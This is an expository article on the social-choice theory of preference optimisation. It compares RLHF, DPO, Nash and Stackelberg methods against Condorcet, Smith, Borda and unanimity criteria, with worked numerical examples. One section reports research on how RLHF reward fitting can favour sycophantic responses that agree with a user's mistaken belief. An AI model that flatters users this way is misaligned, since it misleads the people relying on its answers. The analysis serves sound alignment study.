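# When preference optimisation recovers the preferred outcome: the consistency of RLHF, DPO, Nash and leader-follower methods

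## Pairwise preferences, solution concepts and the meanings of consistency

Preference optimisation is the stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model to fit judgements of the form "response A is better than response B". It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. People can recognise an acceptable answer far more easily than they can explain what makes it acceptable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for using human judgements instead of written specifications.

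A training method turns comparisons into a model by maximising or minimising a mathematical quantity called the objective. Every objective has a solution, the model that perfect optimisation would produce. Ideally, this model gives the response the judges prefer, and often it does. Whether it does depends on the method and on how the judges disagree, and with enough disagreement it becomes unclear what "the response the judges prefer" means.

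### From judgements to a policy

A judge reads two responses from a finite list of candidates for a single prompt and picks the better one. Most of the theory assumes that each judge has a strict ranking of all the candidates and answers every comparison according to it. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, while acknowledging that real people are not perfectly rational.

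The judges' rankings differ, and the *preference function* summarises the differences. For each pair of responses y and y′, it gives the probability p(y ≻ y′) that a randomly drawn judge prefers y to y′. So p(y ≻ y′) and p(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1, and by convention p(y ≻ y) is one half. When p(y ≻ y′) exceeds one half, a majority prefers y, and y *beats* y′.

The preference function doesn't measure how strongly judges feel. p is 0.5 if half the judges passionately favour one answer and half passionately favour the other, or if every judge is indifferent and tosses a coin. Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods they survey take only this function as input, so those methods cannot distinguish the two cases.

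A *policy* is the model's probability distribution over responses to the prompt. It may put all its probability on one response or spread it over several. Comparisons between responses extend to policies by averaging, so p(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a judge prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′.

An objective is a rule that takes a preference function and returns a policy, and a *solution concept* is the part of that rule that determines which policy counts as the answer. Voting theorists have long studied such rules. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that a model trained on comparisons is a probabilistic social choice function, in which the judges are the voters, the responses are the candidates, and the output is a lottery over the candidates.

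The analogy has limits, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) largely studies where the two settings differ. An election has a short ballot that lists every candidate, whereas a language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of responses, and the judges see only a few. What is learned from their judgements must therefore generalise to unseen responses, unseen prompts and people who were not asked. The definitions start with one prompt and a fixed list of candidates because these complications don't arise there.

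Four families of methods matter for what follows.

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a numerical reward to the comparisons and then trains the policy to maximise that reward.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.
- Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains towards the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the response that judges prefer.
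- Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), which Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause proposed in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), has a Leader answer first and a Follower see that answer and try to beat it.

In practice all four include a *reference penalty*, a term of strength τ that penalises the policy for moving away from a fixed starting policy, usually the model before preference training. While τ is positive, the solution gives some probability to every response the starting policy could produce, so it trivially fails a requirement such as "put all the probability on the best response". Liu and colleagues therefore work in the limit where τ shrinks to zero, which they justify by noting that τ is typically small in practice. The definitions of consistency also make most sense in that limit.

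### Two populations of judges

Suppose that in Population 1, 60% of judges rank A above B above C, and the other 40% rank B above C above A. Only the first group prefers A to B and A to C, so p(A ≻ B) = p(A ≻ C) = 0.6. Both groups prefer B to C, so p(B ≻ C) = 1.

| Population 1: p(row ≻ column) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

Five people are enough to produce the pattern, three with the first ranking and two with the second. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use this group, with colours as the responses, and Liu and colleagues use it with other labels.

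In Population 2, 45% of judges rank A above B above C, 30% rank B above C above A, and 25% rank C above A above B. The first and third groups put A above B, so p(A ≻ B) = 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. Likewise, p(B ≻ C) = 0.75 and p(C ≻ A) = 0.55.

| Population 2: p(row ≻ column) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In Population 2, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, a sequence of responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Each judge's own ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the judges' preferences are combined.

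A policy can be preferred on average to a mixture of answers and still lose to one of those answers head to head. In Population 2, judges prefer A to B with probability 0.70 but prefer A to C with probability only 0.45. If one policy always answers A and another chooses B or C with equal probability, judges prefer the first with probability (0.70 + 0.45)/2 = 0.575.

Both populations belong to a family that Pásztor and colleagues use to compare solution concepts. Let α₁, α₂ and α₃ be the shares of judges with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Then p(A ≻ B) = 1 − α₂, p(B ≻ C) = 1 − α₃ and p(C ≻ A) = 1 − α₁. If each share is below one half, all three probabilities exceed one half and the majority preferences form a cycle. If one share is above one half, the majority order is that group's ranking, as in Population 1, where α₁ = 0.6. A small shift in the shares can turn a majority order into a cycle.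 In Population 1, moving 15 percentage points of judges from the ABC group into the others leaves no group with a majority.

### The ideal solution and the estimate

People who say that a training method "works" may have either of two properties in mind, and it pays to keep them apart.

Consistency has two meanings here. The first concerns the ideal solution, which is the objective's solution when the preference function is known exactly, as if infinitely many judges had compared every pair. A method is consistent in this sense if its ideal solution matches the intended outcome. The second is *statistical consistency*, the usual meaning in statistics, which requires the fitted model to converge to the ideal solution as the number of comparisons grows.

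An estimator can be statistically consistent and still converge on the wrong response, in which case more data increases confidence in that response. Most theorems about preference optimisation concern the ideal solution, because removing practical constraints makes it possible to see which aggregation rule an objective applies. Halpern and colleagues remove two constraints for this reason, sparse data and limited models. An intermediate case keeps the infinite data but limits the model. It still concerns the ideal solution, which is now the best one within a restricted class of models.

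For finite data, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 result that maximum-likelihood fitting can converge when the reward is linear in known features and the judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model. This model assumes that p(y ≻ y′) is the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) of the difference between the scalar rewards of y and y′. These conditions are favourable, and they require a single reward to explain everyone's judgements, which is in doubt when judges disagree.

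Sampling error can reverse a majority preference. If 25 judges drawn at random from Population 1 compare A with B, a majority of them will prefer B about 15% of the time, although 60% of the population prefers A. With 101 judges, this falls to about 2%. In Population 2, 25 judges comparing C with A will wrongly put A ahead about 31% of the time. If the results for the other two pairs match the population majorities, the data will then show no cycle. Adding judges reduces these errors, but it does not reduce a mismatch between the ideal solution and the intended outcome.

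For some objectives, the solution depends on which pairs developers show the judges, as well as on how the judges answer. Pásztor and colleagues show that when preferences are cyclic, the reward RLHF fits can favour different responses depending on which pair is missing from the dataset. Unlimited judgements on the same pairs would not remove this dependence. It is therefore fair to ask whether any claimed guarantee holds for every way of sampling pairs or only for even sampling.

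### Winners, losers and the order of the blocks

The definitions of consistency rely on majority comparisons, and ties would complicate all of them. The standard *no-tie assumption* is that p(y ≻ y′) is never exactly one half for two different responses. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, call it minimal and practically reasonable because it holds automatically when the number of judges is odd, and a more precise comparison can break any tie that does arise.

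This is harmless mathematically, but in practice "a more precise comparison" may require many judgements, because language models produce many near-paraphrases that judges can barely tell apart. Being 95% sure of identifying the majority side takes about 65 judgements when p is 0.6 and roughly 6,800 when p is 0.51. Definitions that depend only on whether p is above or below one half do not distinguish between these cases.

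A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other response. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other. A *Condorcet loser* is a response that loses to every other response. In Population 1, A is the Condorcet winner and C is the Condorcet loser, while Population 2 has neither.

A response can be a Condorcet winner even if few judges rank it first. Suppose 40% of judges rank A, C, B, another 40% rank B, C, A, and 20% rank C, A, B. Then 60% prefer C to A and 60% prefer C to B, so C is the Condorcet winner, although only 20% rank it first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues distinguish this from the stronger condition that a majority ranks a response first, as with A in Population 1. Any response that meets this condition is also a Condorcet winner.

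A finite set of responses with no ties and no cycles must have a Condorcet winner. If we start from any response and keep moving to one that beats it, we eventually either return to a response we have already visited, which makes a cycle, or reach one that nothing beats. Without ties, a response that nothing beats is the Condorcet winner.

The converse fails, and Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, relabelled here as W, X, Y and Z. W is a clear winner, beating X, Y and Z with 53%, 52% and 51%. The other three form a cycle in which X beats Y with 51%, Y beats Z with 51%, and Z beats X with 54%.

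Liu and colleagues prove that when there are no ties, the responses always divide in exactly one way into an ordered sequence of blocks S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ. Each block is either a single response or a set whose members form a cycle, and every response in an earlier block beats every response in a later one. In their four-response example, the blocks are {W} and {X, Y, Z}. Population 1 has three blocks, {A}, {B} and {C}, and Population 2 has a single block.

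One response *reaches* another if a chain of majority wins leads from the first to the second, and two responses belong to the same block if each reaches the other. All the wins between two different blocks run the same way, because wins in both directions would create chains in both directions and make the two blocks one. A cycle of blocks would also merge them into one, so the blocks can be ranked in a single order.

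The top block S₁ is the *Smith set*, the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only member of the Smith set. Otherwise, the Smith set has at least three members, since two responses cannot form a cycle.

### Four yardsticks

The least demanding test is *unanimity*, which economists call Pareto optimality. It requires the learned score of y to be higher than that of y′ whenever every judge prefers y to y′. Real judges rarely agree perfectly, but Halpern and colleagues argue that a method that fails this test ignores the strongest possible signal of consensus. They also note that every standard voting rule passes it in the classical setting.

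*Condorcet consistency* requires the policy to put all its probability on the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Shi and colleagues' formal version also requires the solution to be unique, so an objective does not qualify if the winner is only one of several solutions. *Smith consistency* extends the idea to preferences without a winner by requiring the policy to put probability only on members of the Smith set. It implies Condorcet consistency, because the Smith set contains only the Condorcet winner when there is one. It also prevents the policy from putting any probability on a Condorcet loser, which is always alone in the last block.

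The remaining criterion, *pairwise majority consistency*, applies to the whole ranking. If the majority comparisons form a complete ranking, with each response beating every response ranked below it, the learned ranking must match it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an extension of Condorcet consistency from winners to rankings. A majority ranking exists exactly when the majority comparisons contain no cycle, and it is then unique. Liu and colleagues show that some scalar score agrees with every majority comparison if and only if the same condition holds.

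Ge and colleagues require a method to match the majority ranking only if some reward function in the permitted class can produce that ranking. This qualification matters for models of limited capacity, since a method does not fail the test merely because its model class cannot represent the majority ranking.

These four conditions are only partly ordered by strength. Smith consistency is strictly stronger than Condorcet consistency for every preference function. When there is no cycle, pairwise majority consistency is stronger than both, since it fixes the order of all the responses and not just the winner. It then implies unanimity too, because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference. But if there is a cycle anywhere, even far down the order, pairwise majority consistency imposes nothing. In the example with W on top, Condorcet consistency requires the policy to answer W every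 time, while a learned ranking could put W last without violating pairwise majority consistency.

Unanimity is off to one side. Consider four responses and three judges:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | K | L | M | N |
| Judge 2 | N | K | L | M |
| Judge 3 | M | N | K | L |

Smith consistency is a strong condition on majority preferences, but it does not imply the weaker condition that a solution respects unanimous ones. In one example, all three judges prefer K to L, while L beats M, M beats N, and N beats K, each by two votes to one. The four responses form a cycle, so the Smith set contains all of them. A Smith-consistent solution may therefore give probability to L, even though every judge prefers K.

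The criteria also apply to different objects. Unanimity and pairwise majority consistency concern how responses are ranked, so they suit methods that score each response. Condorcet and Smith consistency concern which responses receive probability, and they apply to any policy. A method can therefore meet a criterion of one kind and fail one of the other.

### The ordering the judges intend

One reading of preference data assumes that the responses have a true quality order, that every judge perceives it, and that judges disagree only because their perception is noisy. Ge and colleagues connect maximum-likelihood reward fitting with the tradition of recovering a common truth from noisy reports. If the noise has the Bradley-Terry form, then y beats y′ exactly when y has the higher reward. The majority preference then cannot cycle, the majority ranking is the true ranking, and the four yardsticks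 agree, so any one of them would do.

Population 1 does not fit that story. Under Bradley-Terry, p(A ≻ B) = p(A ≻ C) = 0.6 would force B and C to have the same reward, and the judges would then split evenly between them. They unanimously prefer B. The better description is that there are two groups who want different things, and once that is so, "the intended ordering" does not name anything until someone has said how to weigh one group against the other. Each yardstick contains an answer to that question, or declines to give one:

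| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | B must score above C | No constraint |
| Condorcet consistency | All probability on A | No constraint |
| Smith consistency | All probability on A | Probability only on A, B and C, which excludes nothing |
| Pairwise majority consistency | The ranking A, B, C | No constraint |

The right-hand column deserves some attention. In Population 2 every policy over the three responses passes every test. A policy that always answers B, which loses 70 to 30 against A, is as consistent as any other. So if someone claims that a method handles cycles well, the claim has to rest on something beyond these four definitions. One candidate is the idea that Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, describe as non-domination: an aligned policy is one that no competing policy beats on average, with no appeal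 to a hidden quantity that everyone wants maximised. (Social choice theorists call the resulting distribution a maximal lottery.)

The left-hand column is also open to dispute. Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend the Condorcet winner as a consensus choice that best reflects the population. But in Population 1 the winner, A, is the last choice of 40% of the judges, while B is nobody's last choice. If the 60% care only slightly about the difference between A and B while the 40% detest A, answering B would leave people better off on average. This argument takes *average utility* as the target, and by that standard a method that reliably returns A may be reliably wrong. We cannot tell from the preference function which answer has the higher average utility, because it omits how strongly the judges hold their preferences. *Distortion* measures how much average utility a policy can lose in the worst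 case because that information is missing.

Another family of targets does not assume a single best response. Under these targets, a policy should give *proportional shares*. If 60% of the judges rank A first and 40% rank B first, perhaps the model should answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Such a policy cannot be Condorcet consistent, because Condorcet consistency requires A every time in Population 1. More data or better optimisation cannot resolve this conflict.

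## RLHF with an unrestricted reward model: the Borda winner, not always the majority's choice

RLHF fits a reward model, a function r that assigns a number to each response. As the reference penalty shrinks to zero, the trained policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest fitted reward. RLHF therefore finds the judges' preferred response only if the fitted r gives that response the highest number.

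RLHF is easiest to analyse with an unrestricted reward model, which can assign any reward to each response, independently of the others. Real reward models are neural networks that compute every reward from the same parameters, and this causes further failures.

### When a single reward explains every comparison

Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the rewards that make the recorded answers as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)). If y⁺ is the response a judge chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, this is the same as minimising

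L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons. With unlimited judgements, the sum becomes an average:

L(r) = −E[p(y ≻ y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′))].

Here developers draw y and y′ independently from a *sampling distribution* D over responses. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so one reward can be fixed at zero.

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is true, so that some reward function generates every p(y ≻ y′). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the fit then recovers it. For each pair, the loss is the entropy of the judges' answers plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true split of opinion and the fitted one. The entropy doesn't depend on the rewards, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two splits are equal. The true rewards make every divergence zero, so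 any other minimiser must also reproduce every split exactly. Since σ is strictly increasing, the fitted reward differences must equal the true ones.

In this case RLHF recovers the full ordering of the responses and the reward difference between any two. Which pairs the judges compare matters little, as long as a chain of compared pairs connects every two responses, because reward differences add up along the chain.

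The assumption is much stronger than the absence of cycles. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), a reward function can reproduce all the splits if and only if their log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. If 60% of judges prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, a reward function can fit these splits only if about 69% prefer A to C. If 80% do, the majorities still form the ranking A, B, C, but no reward function reproduces the splits exactly. In Population 2, the log odds around the cycle are 0.85, 1.10 and 0.20, which sum to 2.15 rather than zero.

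### The fit matches averages

Even when no reward function can reproduce the splits, the loss still has a minimum. The central theorem, presented by Halpern and colleagues, is that the fitted rewards rank responses in exactly the order of their *Borda scores*. A response's Borda score is its average probability of being preferred to a comparison response drawn from D. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the 18th century.

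The proof takes one derivative. Changing r(y) slightly changes the loss at the rate

D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y ≻ z)],

where the average is over opponents z drawn from D. At the minimum this rate is zero for every y, which gives

Borda(y) = E[p(y ≻ z)] = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

So the fit has to match each response's average win rate, but not necessarily any individual comparison. Let f(t) = E[σ(t − r(z))], the average win rate the model would predict for a response with reward t. This function is the same for every response and strictly increasing in t. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

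This argument requires two conditions. First, the minimum must be finite. It won't be if the responses divide into two groups and no judge ever prefers a member of the second group to a member of the first, because the fit would then push the two groups infinitely far apart. Second, all responses must face the same mix of opponents. If developers leave out some pairs, that is no longer true, and f is no longer the same for every response.

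Halpern and colleagues trace the balance equation to Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, as did Ford, though all of them assumed the Bradley-Terry model was true. Anderson and colleagues later stated the ranking result in roughly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2024.

A high Borda score indicates broad acceptability, since a response can earn one by doing fairly well against every alternative, even if it loses to a particular rival. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts from this that some of the "safe average" feel of trained models may come from the loss function and not only from deliberate safety tuning. That is plausible, but both causes would make a model bland, so blandness is weak evidence for either.

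### Population 1: RLHF picks B

In Population 1, 60% of judges rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Suppose developers show the judges all three pairs equally often. Each response's Borda score is then the sum of its win rates against the other two, which is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B, and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C. B has the highest score, although 60% of the judges prefer A to B.

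With C's reward fixed at 0, the balance equations give rewards of about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The rewards are finite even though everyone prefers B to C, because C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B.

| Comparison | Judges | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A preferred to C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B preferred to C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The fitted win rates are wrong for every pair, and the one for A against B even favours the wrong response. But each response's total is right. For example, A's two fitted win rates add up to 1.2, the same as its true win rates. Because B always beats C, the fit has to raise B's reward, and since each response has only one reward, this also raises B's fitted win rate against A.

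RLHF therefore fails Condorcet consistency, and so also fails Smith consistency and pairwise majority consistency. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count pairwise wins across five people, get 7, 6 and 2 for the three answers, and find the outcome a counterintuitive reflection of the group's preferences. B may still be the better answer if the target is average satisfaction, but a majority of these judges wouldn't choose it.

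The failure can occur even when the majority is large. With these two rankings, A has a higher Borda score than B only when more than two-thirds of judges hold the first one. The threshold rises with the number of responses. If there are n responses, and the majority ranks A first and B second while the minority ranks B first and A last, A has the higher score only when more than (n − 1)/n of judges rank it first, which is 90% for ten responses.

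Borda still guarantees that a Condorcet loser never comes first and a Condorcet winner never comes last. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average Borda score over D is one half, and a Condorcet loser scores below that while a Condorcet winner scores above it. Borda also satisfies unanimity, meaning that if every judge prefers y to y′, y scores higher. Any judge who prefers y′ to a third response also prefers y to it, so y does at least as well as y′ against every other response and wins every comparison with y′. Ge and colleagues describe Borda as having strong guarantees, including unanimity but not pairwise majority consistency.

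### The winner depends on which pairs the judges see

B's lead in Population 1 comes entirely from its wins over C, so it depends on how often C appears. If developers draw A and B equally often and C less than half as often, A has the highest reward. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline in which the candidates come from the model before preference training. The answer RLHF selects may then depend on how often that earlier model wrote a poor answer that nobody would choose.

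Leaving out a pair altogether can have a larger effect. If judges compare only A with B and A with C, a reward function can match both splits exactly by scoring A 0.41 above B and 0.41 above C. A wins, but B and C tie because the judges never compared them, even though every judge prefers B to C.

In Population 2, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the choice of pairs can make any of the three responses win:

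| Pairs shown equally often | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0 | A |
| A–B and B–C | 1.95 | 1.10 | 0 | A |
| B–C and C–A | −0.20 | 1.10 | 0 | B |
| C–A and A–B | −0.20 | −1.05 | 0 | C |

Whenever one pair is missing from a cycle of three responses, the winner is the response that would have lost the missing comparison. The other two comparisons fit an ordinary ranking with that response at the top, so the data contain no evidence of the cycle.

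Pásztor and colleagues are therefore right that the missing pair matters, but they explain the A–B and B–C case by saying that all annotators prefer A to B and B to C. In their own example, only majorities do (70% and 75%). Their conclusion still holds because, when two pairs form a chain, any majority gives the same order as unanimity would.

The third row of the table also shows why the Borda theorem needs responses to face comparable opponents. With A–B missing, A wins 45% of its comparisons and C wins only 40%, yet C gets the higher reward. C's average is low because it was compared with B, the strongest response in those data, while A was not. The Bradley-Terry fit corrects for the strength of opponents, which is sensible if there is a true scale of quality, but a cycle has no such scale.

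### Taking a majority vote first

Developers can restore the majority's choice by asking several judges about each pair and recording only which response the majority preferred. Every p is then 0 or 1, and the Borda score becomes the share of rivals that a response beats. Ranking responses by this share is the *Copeland rule*. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects already take a majority vote, treating the size of the majority as noise.

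In Population 1, A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so RLHF returns the ranking A, B, C. More generally, when the majority comparisons form a ranking of n responses, the first has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2, and so on, which gives pairwise majority consistency. A Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins and every other response has fewer, even if there are cycles among the other responses. Smith consistency also holds, because a member of the Smith set beats every response outside the set, while a response outside it can beat only other outsiders and so has fewer wins.

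When the data have a clear ranking of this kind, the fitted rewards grow apart without limit. A small penalty on the squared rewards keeps them finite without changing their order. In Population 2, each response has exactly one win, so all three rewards are equal and RLHF leaves the starting policy unchanged.

The drawback of majority voting is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, majority voting keeps the order of the rewards but loses the gaps between them, which standard fitting would have recovered.

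### One label per comparison

Xiao and colleagues use the same mechanism to defend the usual practice of RLHF. They ask why RLHF works so well if it fails nearly every standard test from voting theory, and they answer that in most datasets only one person labels each comparison. A single label is already a 0 or a 1, so nobody has to take a vote, and ordinary RLHF applies the Copeland rule without any change to the loss.

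Xiao and colleagues prove that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, assuming that exactly one labeller compares each pair of responses. They also assume that preferences are strict, with any ties broken arbitrarily. Labellers may compare only some of the pairs, and a labeller's answers may be cyclic.

They also show that two other tests, unanimity and *majority consistency*, still fail. Majority consistency requires that if more than half the judges rank a response first, the method ranks it first too. Unanimity can fail because they define it over the recorded comparisons. When there is one label per pair, every recorded preference is unanimous, and if the labels form a cycle, no ranking can respect them all.

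The result requires every pair to have a label. If some pairs are missing, responses are compared against different sets of alternatives, and counting wins no longer gives the order of the rewards. Xiao and colleagues are looser when describing practice, saying that each comparison usually has at most one labeller. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* repeats the result with the condition that a single evaluator labels each comparison, which a reader could easily take to allow missing pairs.

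A more serious limitation is that, with one label per pair, the "majority" for that pair is one person. The theorem guarantees that RLHF finds the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels, which may not be the Condorcet winner of the population. Suppose three judges drawn at random from Population 1 each label one of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. RLHF is Condorcet consistent in the theorem's sense every time, but it picks B more often than A, the population's Condorcet winner.

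Pooling across prompts is likely to bring back the Borda rule as well. If the same disagreement recurs over thousands of similar prompts, a reward model that generalises between them will fit the average of the single labels. That average is 60% for A over B, as in the original problem.

So the result explains less of RLHF's practical success than it first appears to. It does show that the fitting rule can reproduce a consistent set of 0–1 labels, which is not trivial when cycles exist elsewhere in the data. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of current practice largely incidental, a by-product of the cost of hiring more than one labeller per comparison. If developers collect several labels for each pair and add them all to the dataset, the guarantee disappears. Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the majority vote before fitting, which preserves the guarantee. With enough judges per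 pair, the recorded majority will also usually match the population's, so this recommendation seems more valuable than the defence of single labels.

### Judges who agree but don't look closely

Xing shows that these failures can occur even when all judges share the same true rewards. In his model, some differences are easier to notice than others. The log odds of a correct answer equal the true reward gap multiplied by an attention factor, which varies from pair to pair.

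Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. For a small positive ε, the log odds of the judges' preferences are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. Judges see what is wrong with C when they compare it with B, but mostly miss it when they compare it with A. The majority still prefers the option with the higher true reward in every pair. If all three pairs are shown equally often, the fitted rewards are approximately 8ε/3 for A, 10ε/3 for B and 0 for C, so RLHF ranks B above A.

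Xing notes that the reversal persists when ε = 0.4. At that value, 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, which nearly matches Population 1. Such data could therefore come from two groups with opposed values or from one group whose attention is uneven. In the second case there is a correct answer and RLHF misses it, so B can't be defended as a fair compromise. A majority vote on each pair would recover A, given enough judges, but not if inattention, or a bias towards fluent or confident answers, were strong enough to make a majority wrong.

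Shapira and colleagues give a different counterexample, about groups of responses. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, and ask when the fitted reward favours agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log odds across the two groups favour agreement.

They then construct four responses for which this fails. Responses a and b agree with the user, c and d correct the user, and the sampling probabilities are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in that order. The judges' preferences are:

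| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| a or b | 0.491 |
| a or c | 0.414 |
| a or d | 0.126 |
| b or c | 0.356 |
| b or d | 0.980 |
| c or d | 0.056 |

The average log odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the average fitted reward favours correction by 0.066. They differ because of the 98% preference for b over d. Its log odds of 3.9 outweigh those of the other three comparisons between the groups, which all favour the correcting response. But the agreeing responses' average win rate is only 48%, and the fitted reward follows win rates, as the Borda theorem implies.

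In the same example, the fitted reward ranks d last, at −0.281, just below a at −0.274. Yet d is in the Smith set and 87% of the judges prefer it to a, which is the Condorcet loser because it loses to every other response. d comes last because half of all draws from D are b, the only response that beats d.

### Near-duplicate responses

If adding copies of an opposing answer can change the winner, adding rephrased versions of it can too. Developers can merge exact copies of an answer before training, but near-copies are harder to find. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of variants of an answer depends largely on how developers happened to sample and filter the candidates.

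Population 1 already contains something close to this. C comes immediately after B in both groups' rankings, as a slightly worse version of the same answer would. With only A and B on offer, A wins by 60 to 40. Adding C, which no judge prefers to B, makes RLHF pick B instead.

Even adding a copy that judges can't distinguish from the original can change the winner. In Population 2, with all pairs equally common, the Borda sums are 1.15 for A, 1.05 for B and 0.80 for C, so A wins. If we add C′, a rewording of C, judges split evenly between C and C′ and treat them alike against A and B. A gains 0.45 from its comparison with C′, while B gains 0.75. Their totals become 1.60 and 1.80, so B wins, although no judge's preferences among A, B and C have changed. A's reward relative to C falls from 0.47 to 0.30, and B's rises from 0.34 to 0.51.

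In 2025, Procaccia and colleagues turned this problem into a formal requirement, which Halpern and colleagues describe. It uses a measure of distance between responses. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response sufficiently close to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes the reward of any original response. Standard Bradley-Terry fitting does not meet this requirement, because in the example above the reward gap between A and B changes by about a third of a unit however close C′ is to C.

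Their repair weights each response by how much of the response space it represents. An embedding maps every possible response to a point in a bounded region, and the weight w(y) is the probability that y is the candidate nearest to a point drawn at random from that region. Responses in a crowded area therefore share its weight. The new loss multiplies each pair's term by w(y)w(y′) and adds a small weighted penalty on the squared rewards. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this version is robust to approximate clones, provided that the preference probabilities change gradually as the responses do.

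To illustrate the repair, suppose that A, B and C each represent a third of the space before C′ is added. When C′ is added next to C, the two share C's third, so each has a weight of one-sixth. The comparisons of A with C and with C′ each count half as much as the original comparison of A with C, and together they count the same as it did. If the penalty is negligible, the fitted rewards return to 0.47, 0.34 and 0, and A wins again.

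The weights are reliable only if the embedding captures differences in meaning. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may be close together in an embedding but opposite in meaning, and the method would then give both too little weight. Reweighting also still uses the Borda rule, though with a better choice of opponents. If the three answers in Population 1 represent equal parts of the space, the weighted loss still selects B.

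## Reward models of limited capacity: how a unanimous preference can be reversed

If every judge prefers one response to another, an unrestricted reward model gives the preferred response the higher reward, as the Borda result guarantees. Real reward models share parameters across responses so that they can score ones no judge has seen. Changing the parameters to raise one response's reward therefore changes other rewards too. As a result, training can give the higher reward to a response that every judge considers worse, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

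### Responses, judges and rewards as vectors

Ge and colleagues study the simplest model with this coupling, which they call *linear social choice*. Each response y has a known feature vector φ(y), a list of d numbers, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, r(y) = θ·φ(y). Training adjusts only the weights θ. In practice, according to Halpern and colleagues, developers remove the final layer of a pretrained language model, use the rest as φ, and train one linear layer on top.

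The judges are linear too. Judge i has a vector vᵢ and prefers y to y′ when vᵢ·(φ(y) − φ(y′)) is positive. A linear reward can therefore reproduce any single judge's ranking exactly, so the failures below don't arise because an individual judge's preferences are too complex for the model.

Training minimises

L(θ) = Σ n(y ≻ y′) · ℓ(r(y′) − r(y)),

where n(y ≻ y′) is the number of judges who prefer y to y′, and the loss function ℓ penalises a reward that favours the rejected response. Setting ℓ(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ) gives the Bradley-Terry fit.

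Ge and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind can violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency if ℓ is convex, falls below ℓ(0) somewhere, and is either non-decreasing or strictly convex. If ℓ never fell below ℓ(0), setting all rewards equal would be optimal. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses all meet these conditions. The theorem assumes that the method has every judge's complete ranking, so missing comparisons do not cause the failure.

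### Two kinds of judge and a displaced copy

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, restate the construction and suggest a setting where it matters. In Constitutional AI, developers compare responses according to written principles, and each principle can be treated as a judge. Unanimity is rare among many human raters, but comparisons based on only three or four principles often all agree. A reward model that violates unanimity can then give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

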